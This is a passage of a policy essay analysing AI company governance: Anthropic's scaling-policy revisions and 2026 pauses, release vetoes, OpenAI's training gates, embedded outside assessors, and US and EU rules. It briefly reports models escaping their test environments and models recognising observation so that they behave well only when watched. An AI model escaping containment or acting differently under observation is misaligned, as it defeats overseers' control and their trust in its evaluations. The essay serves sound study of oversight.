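| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | Probably ASL-4, not yet defined |
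| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Compress two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

The last threshold is based on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

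Staff had to run a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of other improvements. They then had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. An inconclusive test therefore led to stricter safeguards, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch.

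If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on one subject. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if it couldn't protect the weights, delete them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the original until ASL-3 security was in place.

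Even this version included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's similar clause, the footnote did not require Anthropic's safeguards to stay better than the other developer's.

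### Claude Opus 4 and the changes before its launch

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic described its decision to apply ASL-3 as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the same policy required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic couldn't show was far enough below the threshold. If staff had tried and failed to show this, the rule determined the outcome. The leaders' preference mattered more if they chose ASL-3 rather than wait for staff to finish the assessment, although the rule still prohibited an ordinary ASL-2 launch in the meantime.

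Preparation had made the cautious choice easier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards before any model required them. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material on weapons. These added only moderate computing costs. The security work included more than 100 controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are such large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch.

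Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding "sophisticated" insiders from the threats the standard covers. These are staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Previously, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

The company reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the safeguards than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair argument about how likely a theft is, but it is weaker on how much damage a theft could do, because one employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unprotected copy.

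The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the old standard by launch day. After the launch, it listed protection against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still needed to improve. This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the requirement because of the launch, but a company that hadn't met the standard could have delayed the model instead.

Anthropic had dropped another commitment on 31 March, about seven weeks before the launch. It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It now promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't develop in neat levels. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time of the launch was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic recorded both changes in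 its public log, so "quietly" is a little unfair, but both made the rule less demanding shortly before Anthropic first had to apply it.

### What the February 2026 version changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models are in the second group, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

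| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use equivalent measures, withdraw the model or pause training | Delay promised only for "highly capable" models, and only in two situations |
| Careless rival close behind | May lower the safeguards, with a public acknowledgement | No promise to delay; must explain the comparison with rivals |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
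| What staff see | Summaries of reports; fuller versions for some | Full risk reports for staff with regular clearance |
| What the public sees | Summaries when a model is released | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

"Highly capable" means roughly what the old AI R&D-5 threshold meant, the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in the following situations:

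- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

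Neither promise applies if one careless company is close behind. The second is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four, all of them careful, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have it for all four only 41% of the time.

The policy still has a fixed safeguard, Anthropic's promise to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous models, the policy replaced lists of required controls with a general requirement for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

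The new version also added vetoes. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would cause much of the harm anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

This is a real gain because the trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer argue that the model's risk is low in absolute terms, they need nobody else's approval. Not every launch comes with a new risk report, so it is also unclear when the two bodies would vote on a model released between reports.

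Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut important information. They receive it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes to have their comments before the board and the trust decide, but doesn't yet require this. The reviewers can't block a model, though their criticism could make it harder for the company to go ahead.

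The rules then in force required the board to approve the February rewrite. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the board's discussion or the trust's advice, so it isn't known whether either body resisted any of the changes. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the log in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent updates can keep a policy accurate, but a threshold constrains a launch less if the company can revise it every month or two.

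### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic (2026) argued that its original plan had partly worked, because the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed staff to build better classifiers and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

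The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

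All this rested on Anthropic's worry that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A critic can accept most of this and still object to the timing. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it reached the levels where it expected the most difficulty. Under the old rule, Anthropic could not train or release a model if the safeguards were impossible to build. Anthropic was open about the change, which answers a charge of dishonesty but doesn't restore the constraint.

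Another problem is that Anthropic judges how dangerous its rivals are, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of them. The required comparison with competitors at least makes Anthropic write down its reasoning, and the extra approvals help if the board and the trust are willing to disagree. However, Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

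In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. However, staying in the race may also make the race more dangerous.

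If Anthropic had an even chance of getting there first, staying in would give an overall chance of 70%, compared with 60% if it stopped. But the advantage disappears if its presence speeds everybody up enough to lower both figures by 10 points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks the company's good example outweighs this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some argue it has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much Anthropic speeds up the field or how much its example helps.

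### Restraint under the looser rule

In spring 2026, after the rewrite, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, though critics of the rewrite might have expected it to release models more freely. The company made a safer version generally available only in June.

The February policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattack. The 2025 version had listed cyberattack only as a subject for further study and had suggested tiered access as one option. The limits on Mythos therefore probably came from a judgement about that model rather than a threshold. Like OpenAI's later restrictions on Astra's cyber functions, the limits reduced the risk from users. They did not address accidents inside the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*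 (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models were among those that escaped their test environments over the summer.

Amodei announced further restraint on 30 November in an essay that also proposed new laws. Anthropic had held back several different things, though some headlines described a six-week delay to a release.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
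| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To try out a limit on AI speeding up its own development |

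Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how long the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the median was 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the 42 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so developers who start training a model later can presumably use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

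Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a delay can hurt a company's market position while barely changing when the technology becomes dangerous. The six-week delay may also have a benefit that the estimate leaves out, if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept that wait in place throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

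### A veto, a preference or a low cost

In the earlier formula, leaders who worry more about the danger estimate a higher expected harm, *p* × *H*, and a convenient moment to pause lowers the cost of delay, *C*. A veto changes the outcome only if the leaders think the delay isn't worth it and someone blocks the release anyway.

There is no public sign of such a refusal in November. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have refused, because the job includes approving development and deployment decisions. But Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided, and didn't describe anyone at Anthropic wanting to go ahead.

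The explanation that pausing did Anthropic little harm has more support. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think it had seriously damaged the company. However, rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the same weekend and may also have affected the price. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also paused training in September. Anthropic therefore gave up less ground than it would have against a rival that kept training.

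The pretraining delay may have set Anthropic back especially little. A commenter called Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of their training. If so, Anthropic might have waited before starting the next pretraining run anyway.

That can't easily explain everything Anthropic did. By Amodei's account, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The pause on general releases had delayed some launches, which costs a company sales. Of these decisions, the pause looks most like a working safety gate, because Anthropic found a specific safeguard inadequate and held back the models that needed it.

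Leaders' preferences are probably the main explanation for the November decisions. Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September. The February policy's promises to delay don't seem to have required those decisions, since by his own account no American company has a long lead, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had strong evidence of every competitor's safety. He and his colleagues apparently did more than they had promised and considered the drawbacks bearable.

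Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the leaders hold the same views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old rule was supposed to determine when Anthropic would stop, but that now depends largely on this belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

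Records from before the announcement could show which of the three explanations is right. If staff had scheduled a training run for November and the officer refused to approve it while Amodei still wanted to proceed, there was a veto. If Amodei proposed the delay himself and the others agreed, the delay was his preference. Logs of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December would show whether it gave up a training run or the delay fell in a gap between runs. The outside evaluators now working inside the company, including METR staff, might be able to check this, since they have access similar to an employee's.

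Anthropic's decision in January will also provide some evidence. If it hasn't met its higher standard by then and a competitor has just released a better model, extending the delay would be expensive. Extending it anyway would count heavily against the low-cost explanation. Resuming on schedule would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic hasn't published the level of security and alignment it wants to reach.

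## Proposals for vetoes that management cannot remove

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was only part of a company policy. Companies can also remove or bypass other checks. Axon replaced its ethics board, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, and OpenAI's leadership can approve a launch without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Several proposals would take some of this power away from management by changing who appoints and pays the reviewers, who sees their findings, or who makes the release decision.

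### Reviewers the chief executive can't dismiss

A company can ignore an advisory board like Axon's. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces in creating such a board, including its legal structure, members and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. The decisions of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts rather than AI models, are already partly binding. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, and a trust funds the board.

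A similar board for releases would need a contract that specifies which models it must approve, what evidence it must see and how long before launch it must see it. Otherwise management could avoid the board by deciding that a model needs no review, as in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Even with such a contract, the members might still judge models poorly, because part-time outsiders would rely on the company's own reports and, if the company chose them, might agree with it about most launches.

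Fixed terms protect a reviewer from dismissal. Suppose three reviewers each hold a veto and serve six-year terms, instead of the SAG's one-year terms. One term ends every two years, and reviewers can lose their seats early only for misconduct. A chief executive who could fill each vacancy would need four to six years to replace all three. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out 75 days apart, so the reviewers would outlast many launches. But fixed terms also protect a careless reviewer, and a reviewer who hopes for a job at the company afterwards still has a reason to please it.

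A protected budget would stop management from withholding resources that reviewers need, such as computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team sometimes lacked. A charter could guarantee reviewers a fixed share of these resources and let the directors enforce it.

None of this helps directors who don't know what is happening in the company. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors, as other large companies commonly do. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to the directors, not to senior management. In 2022, an auditor at OpenAI could have checked the safety board's records to verify Altman's claim of three approvals.

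Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not be good enough to spot bad practices. The auditors also have no veto themselves and can only help the directors use theirs, so they would achieve less at Meta, where the directors are in a weak position to defy Zuckerberg.

### Publishing overrides and protecting whistleblowers

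A company could also promise to publish every override. In the earlier example, executives held a model back only if they expected to lose more than 1 by overriding the reviewers. Suppose the company would lose staff and customers worth 4 if people found out about an override. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8, so the executives launch. If they had to publish the override, the expected loss would be 4, and they would hold the model back.

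Publishing overrides would also give managers a reason to keep reviewers' refusals out of the record. At Google, people familiar with the process said Jen Gennai removed her reviewers' recommendation to block Bard, which would have left no formal override to publish. Reviewers would therefore need to file their first verdicts where managers can't edit them. The company would also have to publish a list of launches that skipped review.

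Whistleblower protection helps when the record is missing or false. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars large developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It probably wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee who reported that an update flattered users too much. Even a protected report doesn't stop a launch unless it reaches someone with a veto in time.

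### Gates before training and staff use

A veto over release comes too late if a model does harm inside the company, as one did at Hugging Face. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI proposed a gate at the training stage, based on safety cases. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make it harder to analyse AI as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

The process has four main steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

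1. The training team argues that the run is safe. It has to cover the training itself, the sandbox that contains the model, and the monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
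4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

These appear to be the clearest individual vetoes OpenAI has described. The dissent report also gives the reviewers a second view of the evidence, although its writer works for the same company. The automatic pause takes effect if nobody responds to an alert, but a busy employee could prevent it by acknowledging alerts without investigating them.

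However, the vetoes belong to managers, whom OpenAI's leadership can replace. Since July 2026, one vice-president has been responsible for both research and safety, so two of the reviewers may be in the same chain of command. If those two share most of their preferences, one's veto adds little to the other's (absorption), which leaves about two effective vetoes instead of three. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is outside management, will have access to the safety cases and so will have a chance to object. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

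The next gate comes before staff use the model. In November, OpenAI described a review of every model at this stage. A refusal disrupts relatively little at that point because engineers don't yet depend on the model. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra's earlier alignment evaluation came before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" leaves room for a small group to use the model before the evaluation, which is reasonable if the group is testing it but less so if it is doing ordinary work.

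### Whether companies should release their strongest models

Some people at AI companies doubt that the strongest models are safe even for internal use. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, Axios reported in November 2026 that rank-and-file researchers and executives were split over how fast to develop AI. Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some experts think people can keep control of much stronger models, while others want to pause the training of new ones.

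The dispute raises the question of whether companies should ever release their most capable models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, supports this. An unreleased model can also help build its successor.

Still, Anthropic's point supports controls on internal use more than it supports release. Releasing a model adds the danger that some of its many users will misuse it, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A rule against ever releasing the strongest models would remove that danger but leave a few companies as the only users of the most powerful AI. Those companies would have an advantage over everyone else, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice faults.

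Unreliable tests are a problem for both sides. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. A model that behaves well only under observation could pass the gates for training, staff use and release. Adding a fourth gate with similar tests would therefore help little.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert human control. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings.

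None of the published terms appears to let an assessor block a training run or a launch. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.

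Two of the terms help the people who hold a veto. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC and can raise concerns with the committee directly, so the committee would no longer depend only on management for information. However, six weeks starting in early December may not coincide with any launch decision.

Apollo has more time, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo's main difficulty is talking to staff, because it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.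 It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scope was "very narrow" and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like", the standard Altman promised in September. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

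In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if OpenAI can launch during that time, the public may learn of a fault only after the model is out. A rule that postponed the launch until publication would let the assessors delay a release, though they still couldn't block it.

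Even a real veto would be weaker if the company could freely choose its assessor. Suppose each of four assessors has an independent 30% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the company can approach them until one approves, the model has a 76% chance of being approved. If a regulator assigns one assessor, the chance is 30%. Lehane endorsed two California bills that address part of this problem. One would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and the other would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. As he describes them, neither bill would assign an auditor to a company.

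### What existing rules require before a release

Laws are harder for management to change than company policies, but most laws that apply to frontier models regulate how companies document their decisions.

| Rule | What it asks before a release | Outside power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on the new model | None in advance; the state can seek fines |
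| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents | None in advance; the state can seek fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable; report to regulators | No prior approval, but the EU's AI Act allows regulators to restrict or recall a model |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary access for government testers | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). A developer must follow its own framework, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. This bars a company from quietly ignoring a veto in its framework, but doesn't require it to create one. According to TensorFeed, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the legally enforceable part of its safety rules. That document leaves the release decision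 with leadership, so enforcing it would also enforce leadership's right to decide. It covers staff use of models only in some cases, limited to the risk of models getting around oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law and appear to have removed the prohibition. Even under the original version, the company would have been the first to judge whether a model was too risky to deploy, because the state could act only if it learned of the danger.

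The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a rule about the release decision itself. Companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The company sets and applies the criteria, so management still decides. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine companies that refuse.

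Products normally stay on the market after launch, and that power could correct this default. It would work slowly if regulators relied on routine paperwork. Under EU rules, OpenAI commits to reconsidering its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if certain changes raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. GPT-6 Astra had a successor after 75 days, less than half of that six-month interval.

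### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order targets models with strong cyber capabilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government can't approve or block a launch. If officials find a problem the company missed, they can try to persuade it to wait, but a company that expects an unfavorable assessment can decline the review.

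The White House finished its testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what test result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or whether a company ignored such a request.

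On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to set up internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord may give directors better information, particularly at companies that had no independent committee of this kind, but it doesn't require companies to wait for an auditor's verdict before a launch.

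### Proposed powers to stop training

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A government veto over training would fix several weaknesses in company vetoes. A chief executive couldn't dismiss the official who said no, and the veto would apply before the model existed and could do harm inside the company. It would also bind competitors in the same country, so each could hold back without falling behind the others.

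But a government veto can also be absorbed. On the line of risk described earlier, an agency with an ideal level of 60 would accept everything a chief executive with an ideal of 50 wanted. Trump has called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. An agency whose head he appointed might therefore rarely use its veto, unless the law gave its officials fixed terms or set standards they had to apply.

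The law would also have to specify whether training needs the agency's approval or can go ahead unless the agency objects. If the agency were too overworked to review a training run, the first rule would block the run and the second would allow it.

On 30 November, OpenAI separately proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the thresholds would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. Developers would judge when they had reached a threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

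Shared thresholds would address the fear that a careful company would fall behind its competitors. However, the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies, what evidence would be enough to pass it, or who could order a pause. Until developers settle who could order a pause, the plan has a veto point but no outside veto player. Each company would presumably judge its own safeguards, and the company most eager to continue would have the strongest reason to find them adequate.

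### Capture, delay, expertise and foreign rivals

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies might help write rules that only they can afford to follow. Lehane accepts that rules could entrench incumbents and wants them to apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. That would spare most startups, but a fast-growing one would face the full cost just as it began to compete. The bigger companies could also push for tests their own models already pass. Publishing the tests and keeping company staff out of the final decision on them would reduce this risk but not remove it.

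A slow veto also delays useful products. A full 30-day review after a company finished its own tests would take up 40% of the 75 days between OpenAI's last two flagship models. Lehane cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", the period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before attackers have similar tools. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of it. Officials could avoid some of this loss by running their tests alongside the company's and letting selected defenders use the model early, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions.

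Weak expertise is a more serious problem for a public agency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe and an agency can't tell which. If it blocks 30% at random, it stops 30 unsafe models and 270 safe ones. Its veto is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good. For the single reviewer in the earlier examples, who stops 70 unsafe models and 90 safe ones, that ratio is only about 1.3. Even random blocking might be worthwhile for catastrophic risks, but a government that expects its officials to know little would do better to hire and train experts first. It could also use outside assessors, as long as it chose them itself.

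A national veto would not bind developers abroad. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that if the United States refused to build very powerful AI, China could overtake it. A domestic law would still remove the competitive pressure that domestic companies put on each other, which may be most of the pressure they face if foreign developers are well behind. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier. OpenAI wants compatible international standards for when development should slow or stop. Such standards would need a way to check that companies abroad had stopped training, and a country that doubted the checks would have a strong reason to let its own companies continue.
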